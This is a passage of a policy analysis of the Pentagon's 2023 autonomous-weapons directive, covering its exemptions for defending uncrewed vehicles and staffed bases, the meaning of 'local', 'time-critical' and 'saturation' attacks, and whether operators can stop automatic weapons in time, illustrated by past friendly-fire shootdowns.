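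The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles doesn't mention time-critical or saturation attacks, and this omission is probably deliberate because it also appears in the directive's flow chart, which helps officials work out whether a weapon needs review. The chart mentions these attacks in its question about crewed platforms and staffed installations, but not in its question about uncrewed vehicles.

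The paragraph adds the condition that the vehicle must be "operationally deployed". The directive doesn't define this phrase, which presumably means on a mission rather than in storage or being tested. The flow chart omits the condition, so an official who used only the chart could exempt a weapon that guards drones parked in a hangar, although the chart is only an aid and the paragraph should prevail.

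Because the two exemptions have different conditions, different rules can apply to the same gun depending on what it defends. For example, an uncrewed boat with an automatic gun might be stationed some distance from an aircraft carrier. If the gun is there to protect the carrier, the networked-defense part of the local-defense exemption applies, and the threat must be a time-critical or saturation attack. If the gun is there to protect the boat, the threat doesn't have to be either kind of attack. A program office that wanted to avoid the senior review would therefore have a reason to describe the gun as protection for the boat, even if everyone expected it to defend the carrier too.

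The 2012 directive was more cautious about unmanned platforms. If communications failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on one was not allowed to start choosing targets that an authorized person hadn't already selected. The 2023 directive dropped this rule. The change has limited effect, because a weapon meant to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode and can't be exempt as semi-autonomous. It could still qualify for the uncrewed-vehicle exemption, but only if an operator could stop it, which is hard to arrange without a link.

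### An armed boat far from anyone

An invented example shows what the missing conditions permit. An uncrewed surveillance boat patrols 200 km from the nearest American while an operator on shore watches it by satellite. The boat carries a gun with a 2 km range that can choose targets and fire by itself. Its radar picks up a small craft 10 km away, heading straight for the boat at 30 knots (about 15 m/s).

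The craft needs more than eight minutes to come within range of the gun. In that time, the operator could look at the camera feed, broadcast a warning, turn the boat away and ask a superior what to do. With only one craft approaching, the operator is not overwhelmed and has plenty of time to approve or refuse a shot. Yet a gun intended to fire without the operator's approval can still be exempt, because the operator can stop it, the craft is an object, and the gun is defending the boat. The exemption paragraph sets no condition about software, so the gun's controller could in principle be an AI agent.

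The result would probably be different if the same gun were on a patrol boat with eight sailors. A single craft that takes eight minutes to arrive is not a saturation attack or, on any ordinary reading, a time-critical one. A gun intended to fire on it automatically would therefore fall outside the local-defense exemption and need the senior review.

It is strange that the looser rule applies to the uncrewed boat. If the approaching craft is hostile, eight sailors could die if the crewed boat waits to fire, while the uncrewed boat would risk only equipment. If the craft is a fishing boat with a broken radio, automatic fire from either boat could kill the same number of innocent people.

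The rules of engagement still apply to the exempt gun and may well require signs of hostile intent before anyone opens fire. Commanders can also switch off the automatic mode, but neither control is a check on the gun's design.

### Why a machine's defense carries fewer conditions

No official quoted in press accounts of the January 2023 briefings explained this change, so the reasons have to be inferred. The most obvious is that the armed forces were buying many more uncrewed vehicles. DefenseScoop's coverage of the new directive described a military that was "embracing artificial intelligence, unmanned platforms" and other technology that could give weapons more autonomy. If the policy had exempted only the defense of crewed platforms, three busy officials would have had to review a growing number of ordinary defensive weapons.

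Some of these vehicles are also expensive, and adversaries do attack them. In June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone that cost more than $100 million. In August 2022, an Iranian ship started towing a small American sail-powered drone in the Gulf and released it only after a US patrol ship and a helicopter arrived.

The second incident suggests a reason for dropping the condition about time. Towing a boat away or boarding it to steal its sensors takes time. A crew can try other defenses before shooting, such as cutting the tow rope or pushing a ladder away, but an empty boat has nobody to do this. If the exemption applied only to very fast or very large attacks, it would not cover one of the main dangers to an uncrewed vessel.

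This is a reason to arm the boat, but it doesn't show that the weapon must choose its own targets. An operator watching a slow boarding attempt can select the target, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous and exempt anyway. Automatic fire becomes necessary only if the operator can't respond in time, perhaps because the satellite link is too poor to carry an order to fire. But a link that poor usually can't carry an order to stop either, and a weapon the operator can't reliably stop isn't operator-supervised.

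The argument is stronger when one person supervises many boats. An operator with thirty of them might be able to stop the occasional mistake but not approve every shot. As in a saturation attack, there are too many decisions to make at once, but the cause is a shortage of operators rather than the number of attackers. This gives the Pentagon a reason to want a wider exemption than the one for crewed ships. The Pentagon could also create the need for automatic fire by assigning fewer operators.

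Losing an uncrewed boat may also put people in danger. If a crewed ship relied on the boat to detect missiles, its loss could leave the ship without warning of an attack. An enemy that captured the boat could also gain useful technology. These harms are serious, but they depend on the boat's role, and the exemption applies equally to boats whose loss would do little harm.

There is therefore a fairly strong case for treating uncrewed vehicles like crewed ones, but only a weak one for giving them a looser rule. The drafters could have treated both alike by repeating the conditions about local defense and the kind of attack. If they thought those conditions would exclude slow attacks such as boarding, they could have exempted weapons that respond to an attempted attack of any speed. As written, the paragraph may exempt a weapon that fires on a boat merely for approaching.

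### Kallenborn's robot dog and other objections

Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the new paragraph makes it easier to develop armed ground robots. He used the example of Spot, a robot dog. An enemy could attack Spot while it carries supplies, so giving it an autonomous cannon to defend itself would not require senior approval. If the robot then wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could fight, as long as it didn't target humans. Kallenborn said the word "defending" covers a great deal, because almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be said to defend it.

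The paragraph doesn't limit where a robotic vehicle goes or why, and it has no rule against provoking a fight. The vehicle could take part in an attack and still carry an exempt weapon, since advancing toward the enemy tends to create threats that it can then defend itself against.

His example is less alarming in practice than on paper, though. An operator must supervise the cannon, which he didn't mention. The limit to materiel also matters more on land than at sea, because the most likely threats to a supply robot include soldiers with rifles. An exempt cannon could fire on a small drone but not on the soldiers. An army that accepted those terms would probably choose a weapon that shoots down drones and rockets, much as Trophy does for tanks. To fight tanks, the robot would need an anti-tank weapon, and a designer would have trouble explaining why a supply carrier needs one only for defense.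 But "defending" has no definition, so the explanation might be accepted.

Human Rights Watch wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and rules to ensure meaningful human control over the rest. The directive does distinguish between weapons that target people and those that target equipment, but the group thinks it does so mainly by loosening the rules for equipment. With senior approval or a waiver, weapons that target people are still allowed.

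This objection is more to the absence of a ban than to the exemption. The group concedes that the exception for time-critical and saturation attacks "may be legitimate", although it mistakenly calls the exempt weapons semi-autonomous. The concession depends on conditions that the newer exemption for uncrewed vehicles lacks, so someone could accept the group's reasoning about local defense and still reject that exemption.

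Human Rights Watch also recalls the criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military first used them unarmed, for surveillance. The 2023 rules on modified weapons, which it suggests could be an answer, are only a partial one. The directive doesn't apply to an unarmed boat. If the Navy later adds a supervised gun to protect the boat from other vessels, the modification is exempt because the exemptions override the rule on modifications. The boat can therefore become autonomously armed without the three senior officials considering it.

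This question may soon come up in real programs. Tan says Project Whiplash, a reported effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually produce fully autonomous weapons. The jet skis will need the senior review if their weapons are meant to hunt enemy boats on their own, but not if the weapons are meant only to protect the jet skis and an operator can stop them, even though the hardware could be identical.

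## What counts as local defense and as a time-critical or saturation attack

Even if a supervised gun fires only on objects and protects people at a base, the local-defense exemption covers it only if it is also meant "for local defense" and "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The directive's glossary doesn't define these terms or "static", "onboard" and "networked", the words for the permitted kinds of defense. The terms are therefore open to interpretation, although Horowitz told reporters that one aim of the rewrite was "a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

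The best evidence of what these terms mean is the rest of the directive and the weapons the drafters had in mind in 2012. An interpretation that would have required senior officials to review the Phalanx gun or the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot is almost certainly wrong. Joint doctrine, the armed forces' shared guidance on how to fight, also helps, but it was written to organize air defense rather than to decide which weapons need a policy review.

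Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill in June that would write the directive's review process into law. The bill's prospects were uncertain, but if Congress copied the exemption word for word, the Pentagon could no longer clarify "local" on its own by revising the directive.

### Local, static and onboard

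"Local" normally means nearby, but the exemption doesn't say what has to be near the base. It could be the weapon, the place where the weapon hits its target, or the edge of the area it protects. This hardly mattered under the 2012 directive because, as Scharre reads it, the weapon had to be in the same place as the people.

The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), a nonbinding advisory, defines several terms that resemble "local defense". The narrowest is self-defense, in which a force protects itself with its own weapons. The advisory warns that permission to do this may not extend to protecting anyone else. The exemption is broader than self-defense because it lets a weapon protect a whole base.

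A "base defense zone" is the airspace around an air base, out to the range of the short-range weapons that defend it. Defining "local" this way would suit Phalanx, but Patriot and Aegis missiles can hit aircraft dozens of kilometers away. Planners also use a "base security zone", which covers all the space around a base from which an enemy could attack its people, equipment or approaching aircraft. This zone extends a few kilometers if the threat is mortars, but it would include whole countries, too large an area to call local, if the threat is a missile with a range of 2,000 km.

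"Point defense" is the best fit for "local defense". It protects "limited areas", normally around vital forces or installations. The advisory's examples are a missile unit or a jammer placed to protect an airfield or a group of ships around an aircraft carrier. The definition limits the area the weapon protects but not how far away it can hit an attacker. Aegis and Patriot can both do point defense, although commanders also use them to protect much larger areas. The match is good but not conclusive, since the directive never mentions point defense.

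"Static" is easier to interpret. It probably describes the defense of a fixed place, whether or not the weapon can move. For example, Patriot launchers travel by road, and a crew can set them up beside an airfield and later move them.

The exemption covers defense of installations and platforms. An infantry company on foot is neither, so an automatic gun that protects it from drones doesn't clearly qualify. A gun on a crewed vehicle can defend that vehicle under the exemption, and soldiers walking alongside may benefit. A company's overnight camp might count as an installation, but the directive doesn't define "installation".

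"Onboard" means that the weapon is on the ship, aircraft or vehicle it protects. Phalanx and Israel's Trophy are clear examples.

### What "local" excludes after 2023

In a networked defense, radars, launchers and control stations share data, so the weapon can be far from the base or ship it protects. The 2023 directive allows this for both bases and ships.

For ships, the new wording may have changed less than it seems to. Suppose that in 2015 an Aegis destroyer in automatic mode was protecting a carrier 10 km away. The destroyer's defense of itself was clearly "onboard", but it was unclear whether its defense of the carrier was, even though protecting carriers is one of an Aegis destroyer's main jobs. The 2023 text removes that doubt, which supports the claim that officials were clarifying the policy. For bases, the new wording does expand the exemption, because the old wording did not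 obviously cover a launcher far from the base.

Once the weapon can be elsewhere, "local" can no longer describe its location. People who interpret rules usually avoid treating a word as meaningless if it has another plausible meaning, though a lawyer could conclude that "local" now has no effect. The word could require the weapon to destroy its target near the base, but this is unlikely because it would exclude long-range shots by Aegis and Patriot. The remaining possibility is that "local" limits what the weapon protects to a particular base or platform and its surroundings.

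On that interpretation, the directive sets no maximum distance between the base and the launcher. A missile battery 200 km away can qualify if it is used to stop attacks on the base. A weapon that keeps hostile aircraft out of a whole region can't qualify, even if the region contains a dozen bases. The practical test is whether the operators can name the base or ship that an incoming object threatens. This is the most sensible reading of "local", but the text doesn't require it.

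Exempt weapons must also keep their engagements within the time and area that the commander intends. The 2012 version limited only time, and Scharre concludes from the added limit on area that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". But a commander could choose an area the size of the Philippine Sea and still comply, so this requirement doesn't ensure that a defense is local.

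Networks also make it harder to say what the "weapon system" is. Tan expects that individual weapons may become parts of a larger mesh of intelligent, connected platforms, which would make policies that cover one weapon system at a time harder to apply. If software assigns any launcher in the network to any incoming missile, each launcher may look like local defense when officials examine it separately, even though the whole network defends a region. The directive doesn't specify whether officials should classify the launcher or the network.

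### The missing word in the flow chart

The Department of Defense's flow chart includes the question of whether an operator-supervised anti-materiel weapon is meant to "defend platforms or installations with onboard personnel against time-critical or saturation attacks". The chart omits the directive's terms "local", "static" and "networked", and replaces "intercept attempted" with the looser "defend … against".

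The drafters probably left "local" out of the chart to make a long sentence fit in a box, though they may have thought the word added nothing to the defense of a base or a ship. The chart uses "onboard" for personnel on both installations and platforms, while the paragraph it summarizes uses "with personnel" for installations and "onboard" only for platforms. This suggests that the drafters merged the two phrases to save space, so the missing words are weak evidence of what the policy means.

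Someone who used only the chart might exempt a drone that hunts for missile launchers in another country, because destroying the launchers defends a base against missile attack. That exemption would be very hard to justify under the full sentence, which should take precedence over the chart.

### Whether "time-critical" describes the attack or the threat

"Time-critical" can mean that a particular incoming missile leaves too little time for a person to approve the defensive shot, or that missiles of its type usually do.

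When officials decide whether to exempt a new weapon, they can only consider the class of attack it is meant to stop, not a particular attack. The exemption depends on how the weapon is "intended to be used", and officials should document their decision before formal development, years before anyone fires at the base. At that stage, they can ask what the weapon is designed to stop and how much warning its crew will normally have.

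The particular situation matters when the weapon is used, because combatant commanders may not use an exempt weapon outside the exempt purposes without senior approval. If a crew switched a gun to automatic only to avoid staying up to watch for slow cargo planes, that use would not be time-critical, even if the manufacturer had designed the gun to stop missiles.

The crew can't classify every object on the radar before the gun fires. If they had time to do that, they would have time to approve the shots. A workable rule is for the commander to decide, before switching to automatic, whether fast or massed attacks are a realistic danger at that place and time. This rule would allow automatic fire on a ship within range of hostile missile batteries, but not on a ship in its home port on an ordinary day. The commander could also set the weapon to ignore slow objects. The directive doesn't specify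 any of this, so two reasonable commanders could apply it differently.

Targeting staffs may call a mobile launcher "time-sensitive" because it will soon drive off and hide. Under the exemption, the time pressure has to come from the attack being defended against, so a one-minute chance to hit the launcher doesn't make the launcher's own attack time-critical.

### One slow drone

In a hypothetical attack, a drone flies toward a base at 50 m/s (180 km/h), which is slow for a weapon. The defenders want to stop it at least 1 km away.

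If radar finds a drone at 25 km, the defenders have eight minutes to respond. An operator can study the track, check whether a friendly unit is flying a drone and ask a superior for permission. If the drone flies low behind trees and the radar finds it at 2 km, they have 20 seconds, which is enough for one decision at best once the radar has a reliable track.

An attack by a slow drone can be time-critical if the defenders detect it late. A program office that wants the exemption for a counter-drone gun should therefore have to show how late its sensors will usually find the target, rather than just describe the threat as "drones". This reading follows from the purpose of the phrase "time-critical", though an official could argue that the phrase covers any attack that requires a quick response.

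Procedures can also use up the available time. The U.S. Air Force warns that inside the United States, coordination with local, state and federal agencies could delay the point defense of a base. If that coordination took ten minutes, the eight-minute attack would leave no time for approval, but an automatic gun is a poor remedy for slow coordination. "Time-critical" makes more sense if it refers to the time one trained and authorized person needs to approve a response, because otherwise a base could qualify for the exemption by slowing its own approval process.

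Some drones over a base may not be attacking it. Vincent describes a surge of unauthorized drones over US bases, including reports of coordinated swarms that stayed for long periods and raised fears of spying. A drone that photographs a base for an hour is a security problem but not a time-critical attack. Guards often can't tell whether a drone carries a camera or a bomb, so a gun designed to stop attacks may encounter both types. A gun meant to shoot down every trespassing drone is harder to fit into the local-defense exemption. A jammer may not need that exemption, since non-lethal jammers have their own.

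Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026 doesn't settle the question. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the department said the memo does not change existing rules on operational use. The memo calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and it tells services not to repeat a system's safety review for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. In the November version, Vincent reports, Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. He did not redefine "time-critical", but officials who want to please him have a reason to read it broadly.

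### How many attackers make a saturation attack

In ordinary military usage, a saturation attack sends more missiles, aircraft or drones than the defense can handle. The limit could be the number of interceptors, the number of targets the radar can track or the number of decisions people can make.

The number of firing decisions operators face should matter most for the exemption. Automatic fire can help if a base has enough interceptors but its operators can't approve the shots quickly enough. It can't make up for a shortage of interceptors, such as when a base has ten and fifty drones are coming.

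Suppose one operator needs ten seconds to judge each drone. If fifty drones arrive evenly over two hours, the operator has more than two minutes for each decision, so the attack is large but doesn't saturate the operator. If all fifty arrive within two minutes, the operator can judge only twelve in that time. Saturation is therefore better defined by the number of drones arriving per minute, relative to the crew the base would normally have, than by a fixed number of drones.

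The exemption covers "time-critical or saturation attacks," so an attack only has to be one of the two. A single fast missile qualifies because it leaves so little time to respond. A large group of slow drones may qualify even though each drone alone would leave plenty of time.

As with the eight missiles in the earlier example, the exemption matters only if an operator can't select the attackers as one group.

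### A launcher that has not fired

To intercept something is to stop it on its way, and "attempted" suggests that the attack has begun but hasn't yet succeeded. A missile in flight fits both words, but a missile on a truck parked 300 km away doesn't.

Military doctrine makes a similar distinction, although it treats the two operations as complementary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Doctrine for Joint Theater Missile Defense* (1996) lists "active defense" and "attack operations" as separate ways to protect forces from missiles. Their *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) places attack operations under "offensive counterair" and air and missile defense under "defensive counterair". The overall mission includes destroying enemy missiles "both before and after launch".

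Someone who wanted to exempt a strike on a launcher could cite the same 2017 publication, which describes regional air and missile defense as defensive operations "supported by" attack operations. In that sense, bombing the launcher is part of a defensive plan. They could also read "attempted" as criminal law does. A person can attempt a crime before completing it, so a crew that has raised its missile and started the countdown has arguably begun to attack.

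This argument may stretch the word "attempted", but "intercept" is a bigger obstacle, because nothing has been launched yet. Destroying the empty launcher after its first shot wouldn't intercept anything either. The strike would also have to count as local defense, which is difficult for a weapon that searches distant territory for launchers.

Aircraft are harder to classify. A bomber flying toward a ship may not have released its missiles, so in one sense it too is a launcher that hasn't fired. But it is already approaching, militaries routinely speak of intercepting aircraft, and Aegis and Patriot were built to shoot at them. An approaching bomber therefore probably qualifies if it is attacking the ship, while the same bomber parked on its runway does not. A bomber circling 300 km away is somewhere in between, and the text gives no distance or time at which its attack begins.

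### Six cases, from a ship's gun to a launch site

The table assumes that each weapon fires only on materiel and that an operator can stop it. The answers are interpretations of the directive's text, not Pentagon decisions about particular programs.

| Weapon and use | Local defense of a staffed base or crewed platform? | Time-critical or saturation attack? | Intercepting an attempted attack? | Exempt? |
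|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's close-in gun against missiles | Yes, onboard | Yes | Yes | Yes, clearly |
| A counter-rocket battery at a base | Yes, static | Yes | Yes | Yes, clearly |
| An interceptor drone launched 40 km in front of a base | Probably, if it protects that base | Depends on the speed and number of attackers | Yes, if the attackers are already on their way | Uncertain |
| A defense network covering Guam | Yes for the bases, doubtful for the whole island | Yes for missile salvos | Yes | Probably for base defense, doubtful for the network as a whole |
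| A space-based interceptor protecting the United States | Probably not | Yes | Yes, after launch | Probably not |
| A weapon that finds and strikes launch sites | Very unlikely | Possibly | No | No, with high confidence |

The ship's gun fits the exemption most clearly because the exemption was meant for weapons like it. The counter-rocket battery fits almost as clearly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that enemies have often fired rockets, artillery and mortars at air bases and forward positions, and these projectiles arrive too quickly for a person to approve each defensive shot. But automatic return fire would fall outside the exemption, as in Kendall's example of the tank.

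It is unclear whether the interceptor drone qualifies for the exemption. Since 2023 it hasn't had to start from the base, but moving the defense forward gives people more time to respond. An attack drone flying at 50 m/s needs more than 13 minutes to cover the 40 km to the base, so an operator can approve the interception if only one is coming. A cruise missile at 300 m/s covers the same distance in a little over two minutes, and the case for automatic fire would be strong if thirty came at once.

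What triggers the launch also matters. If the network detects drones heading for the base and sends interceptors to meet them, the purpose looks like local defense. If an interceptor patrols near the base for an hour and attacks any drone it finds, the purpose looks more like hunting drones than defending the base. Some of those drones may be headed elsewhere, and others may belong to civilians.

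The Pentagon's plan to protect Guam with a network of missile defenses raises the question of how large a protected place can be. The island is about 50 km long and has a major air base and a naval base, but most of its residents live outside them. Stopping a missile aimed at the air base is local defense on almost any reading. Stopping one aimed at a town may not be, because a town isn't an installation in the usual military sense.

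Officials could treat the whole island as one installation. That would make the network easier to classify, but "installation" would then mean any territory with bases on it. The U.S. Air Force describes another approach, in which commanders assign Patriot batteries and similar weapons to protect assets on a defended list. If the list contained only bases, the case for exemption would be strong. If it also contained power stations and civilian ports, officials would have to decide whether those count as installations with personnel. They do in the ordinary sense of the words, but a military reader would probably take "installation" to mean a base.

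Golden Dome, the missile shield planned for the United States, includes weapons for local defense and weapons that defend much larger areas. President Trump ordered it on 27 January 2025 under the name "Iron Dome for America". The U.S. Air Force suggests that the point defenses of air bases could become part of such a system. A short-range gun at one of those bases would still count as local defense, regardless of which program paid for it.

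The space-based interceptor meets the time condition. An intercontinental missile's engines burn for roughly three to five minutes, and an interceptor meant to hit it in that time has to leave almost at once. But while the engines are burning, the defenders usually can't tell exactly where the missile will land, so they can't name the base they are protecting. The system protects a country, and may have to do so over another continent, so it is hard to call this defense local. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use the term "global missile defense" for operations that affect more than one regional command.

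An interceptor that picks its own targets should go to senior review unless the Pentagon changes the directive's text. A supporter of the exemption could argue that it applies because many likely targets of a nuclear attack are bases with people on them and the directive allows networked defense at any distance. But the same reasoning would exempt almost any weapon that protects the country, and "local" would no longer exclude anything. If an operator first selects the missile or the particular salvo, the interceptor is semi-autonomous and doesn't need this exemption.

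The same is true of a strike on a launch site if a pilot selects the launcher. But Trump's 2025 order also called for ways to defeat missile attacks before launch, so the Pentagon may one day want a weapon that selects launchers by itself as part of the same missile shield.

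## Whether an operator can stop the weapon in time

The local-defense exemption applies only to operator-supervised weapons, so a person must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive doesn't specify how quickly the person must be able to do this or how much damage is acceptable.

For this condition, the Department of Defense requires only that the weapon be "designed to provide operators with the ability" to step in, so a working stop button could satisfy the definition even if the operator is exhausted or badly trained. The directive's rules on training and controls apply to exempt weapons too, but they aren't conditions of the exemption.

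The override window is the time in which a stop order can still prevent the damage. Within it, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene and give the order, and the weapon has to respond. If the operator is slow at any one of these steps, the order may come too late.

### A gun and a two-second reaction

An automatic gun that fires 4,500 rounds a minute, the rate usually given for recent versions of Phalanx, fires 75 rounds a second. If the operator takes two seconds to react, the gun fires 150 rounds before it stops. If those rounds travel at an average of 1,000 m/s toward a target 1.5 km away, more than 110 of them are still in the air at that point, and the operator can't stop them.

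Two seconds is optimistic because it covers only the time to press the button after recognizing the mistake. If the operator first needs 10 seconds to judge the target, the gun could fire 900 rounds before it stops. In practice it would probably destroy the target with a short burst long before then, and the operator can prevent the next burst but probably not that first one.

Whether the first burst does unacceptable damage depends on what it hits. Far out at sea it may only waste ammunition, but over a town the rounds that miss could fall on people unless they self-destruct in flight. The same gun, with the same operator and button, could therefore meet the definition in one place but not in another.

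Missiles can give operators more time to intervene. Patriot's operators can abort an interceptor after launch, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot and other Army air defenses for more than 35 years. If an interceptor flies for 20 seconds, the crew has up to 20 seconds to abort it.

### Too slow to approve, but quick enough to veto

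The exemption exists because operators are sometimes too slow to approve each shot, but it relies on them to veto a wrong one in time. To do either, an operator has to identify the object on the screen.

The Patriot missile system can run in semi-automatic or automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, as Hawley describes it, the system fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. The modes differ mainly in what happens when the operator runs out of time. An enemy missile may get through in semi-automatic mode, and the system may shoot down a friendly aircraft in automatic mode.

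The earlier example of a ship facing eight missiles shows how much a veto can achieve. Suppose the computer has also misclassified a friendly aircraft as a ninth missile. One operator checks the nine objects in random order, taking 10 seconds on each and making no errors. The ship waits until the last possible moment to fire, and its interceptors take 6 seconds to arrive.

| | Missiles at 300 m/s | Missiles at 900 m/s |
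|---|---|---|
| Objects checked before the ship must fire | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Chance of finding the friendly aircraft in time | 67% | 11% |
| Objects checked if the operator can also abort interceptors in flight | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Chance of finding the friendly aircraft in time | 78% | 22% |

The figures are illustrative and overstate the operator's ability to stop the weapon, since a real weapon in automatic mode would probably fire earlier and a real operator would make mistakes. Even so, the veto is nearly useless against the faster missiles. Being able to abort in flight helps, because the operator can still veto a shot after the deadline for approving one, but here that allows time for only one more check.

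A veto can be easier than an approval because the operator should be fairly sure that a target is hostile before approving a shot, but one good reason for doubt may be enough to stop it. For example, an operator could quickly veto a shot at an object that has just taken off from a friendly airfield. A display that marked doubtful objects would also let the operator check those first, but only if the computer can identify which of its classifications are doubtful. However, an operator who vetoes on slight doubt will sometimes let a real missile through.

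These advantages disappear against a single very fast attack. The crew of an armored vehicle cannot veto an interception that has to happen within half a second, so they can only decide beforehand whether to switch the system on.

### Four mistaken shootdowns

Official inquiries have examined several cases in which American air defenses fired on the wrong aircraft. The table lists four.

| Date | Aircraft shot down | What the crew or computer took it for | Deaths | How the weapon came to fire |
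|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 1988 | Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner | An attacking fighter jet | 290 | The captain of USS Vincennes decided to fire |
| 22 March 2003 | British Tornado | A missile that homes in on radar | 2 | A Patriot crew decided to fire |
| 2 April 2003 | US Navy F/A-18 | A ballistic missile | 1 | Patriot fired automatically |
| 22 December 2024 | US Navy F/A-18F | A cruise missile | 0 | The captain of USS Gettysburg decided to fire |

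Only the third incident clearly involved automatic fire, so there is less evidence about people failing to veto a weapon than it may appear from the list. The other three are still relevant because an operator deciding whether to veto a shot looks at the same displays and can misread them in the same ways.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from an airport that the Iranian military also used. The ship's Aegis system correctly measured the airliner as climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending toward them. Navy investigators blamed stress and said the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. If Aegis had been in automatic mode and about to fire at the airliner for some other reason, that crew probably would not have stopped it.

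That doesn't make the accident purely a human failure, because a system can measure altitude correctly and still present it in a way that a frightened crew misreads. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents, uses the Vincennes as one of its four cases. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defense systems, examines Flight 655 and the Patriot shootdowns in its discussion of problems with human-machine interaction.

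#### The Tornado

In the Tornado's case, the information reaching the Patriot crew was wrong or missing. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry. The aircraft was descending toward its base in Kuwait when the Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which flies toward a radar to destroy it. The classification rules covered such missiles from all over the world, but the inquiry thought they should have covered only the known threat from Iraq.

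Several safeguards failed at once. Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers coded radio queries, a system called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). The Tornado's transponder apparently had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF query that all coalition aircraft could answer. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only limited information about the surrounding air traffic. The battery's crew followed the rules of engagement for self-defense.

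The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide and that, if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as the first appearance of the track and the point at which the crew had to act. The crew could have radioed the neighboring battery in a minute but could hardly have checked anything in 10 seconds. If the inquiry is right, the crew had some time to spare, but their training and screens gave them no good reason to use it.

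#### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any Patriot fired. Hawley explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone readied a launcher.

Radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, which he either didn't know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found the F/A-18 with its own seeker and destroyed it.

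The director was trying to supervise the system but in effect ordered it to fire. He could have fully understood the danger of shooting down a friendly aircraft and still caused a shootdown, because he had lost track of what the system would do by itself. The 2023 directive addresses this kind of mistake by requiring controls to show which actions the operator has to take and which ones the system will take by itself.

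An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unfair and called the board's reasoning hindsight bias. He doubted that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged the F/A-18. The crew could abort the interceptor, but they had only seconds to realize that the missile they had fired at didn't exist.

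#### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

In an unclassified summary of its study of Patriot's performance in the war, the Defense Science Board (2005) called the missile defense itself a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and stopped eight and probably the ninth. None of the nine damaged coalition forces.

These nine missiles arrived over 30 days, during which coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The board estimated that the 60 or so Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could lead to a shootdown.

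A system that almost never misidentifies a friendly aircraft can still be wrong in a large share of the cases in which it is about to fire, which are the only cases in which an operator needs to decide whether to stop it. Suppose there were two million observations and the computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in a million. It would make two such mistakes. If it also identified all nine real missiles, two of its eleven reports of a missile would be false. By Hawley's count, the actual record of US units was also two wrong engagements out of eleven, or 18%, though eleven engagements are too few for that percentage to predict future errors well.

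The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation would have suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to the 2003 Iraq war. It recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The exemption, issued seven years later, sets no condition on how many friendly or civilian aircraft are flying nearby, though in 2003 that mattered at least as much as the kind of attack.

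#### The Gettysburg

The Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser, was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea after an attack by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The cruiser's IFF system had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on duty didn't know it wasn't working. The ship's data link was unreliable, and the crew had reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land. A radar plane overhead was having problems with its radar.

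The first missile hit a jet that was coming in to land, after its two crew members had ejected. About a minute later, the crew of a second jet approaching the carrier saw another missile turn toward them. It missed by one or two plane lengths. The cruiser's crew ignored or didn't hear calls for a ceasefire. By the time commanders saw the danger, it was too late to warn of friendly fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

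Investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", but also found that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor understanding of the situation. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The U.S. Navy's summary cites the lack of joint training and of "forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that people who might have challenged the decision didn't do so strongly enough.

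Because the captain chose to fire, the case shows, if anything, that human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, not that automatic fire is more dangerous. It also shows how a veto can fail at the last step, when someone has recognized the mistake and ordered a stop but the people at the controls don't act on the order.

In a more recent case, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es on 1 March 2026, US time, and all six crew members survived, according to JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in 'apparent friendly fire,' American military says* (2026). US Central Command said it was investigating the cause. No findings appear to have been published, so it is unclear whether automation played any part, and the case can't yet be used as evidence for or against an operator's ability to stop a weapon in time.

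### Why crews believe the computer

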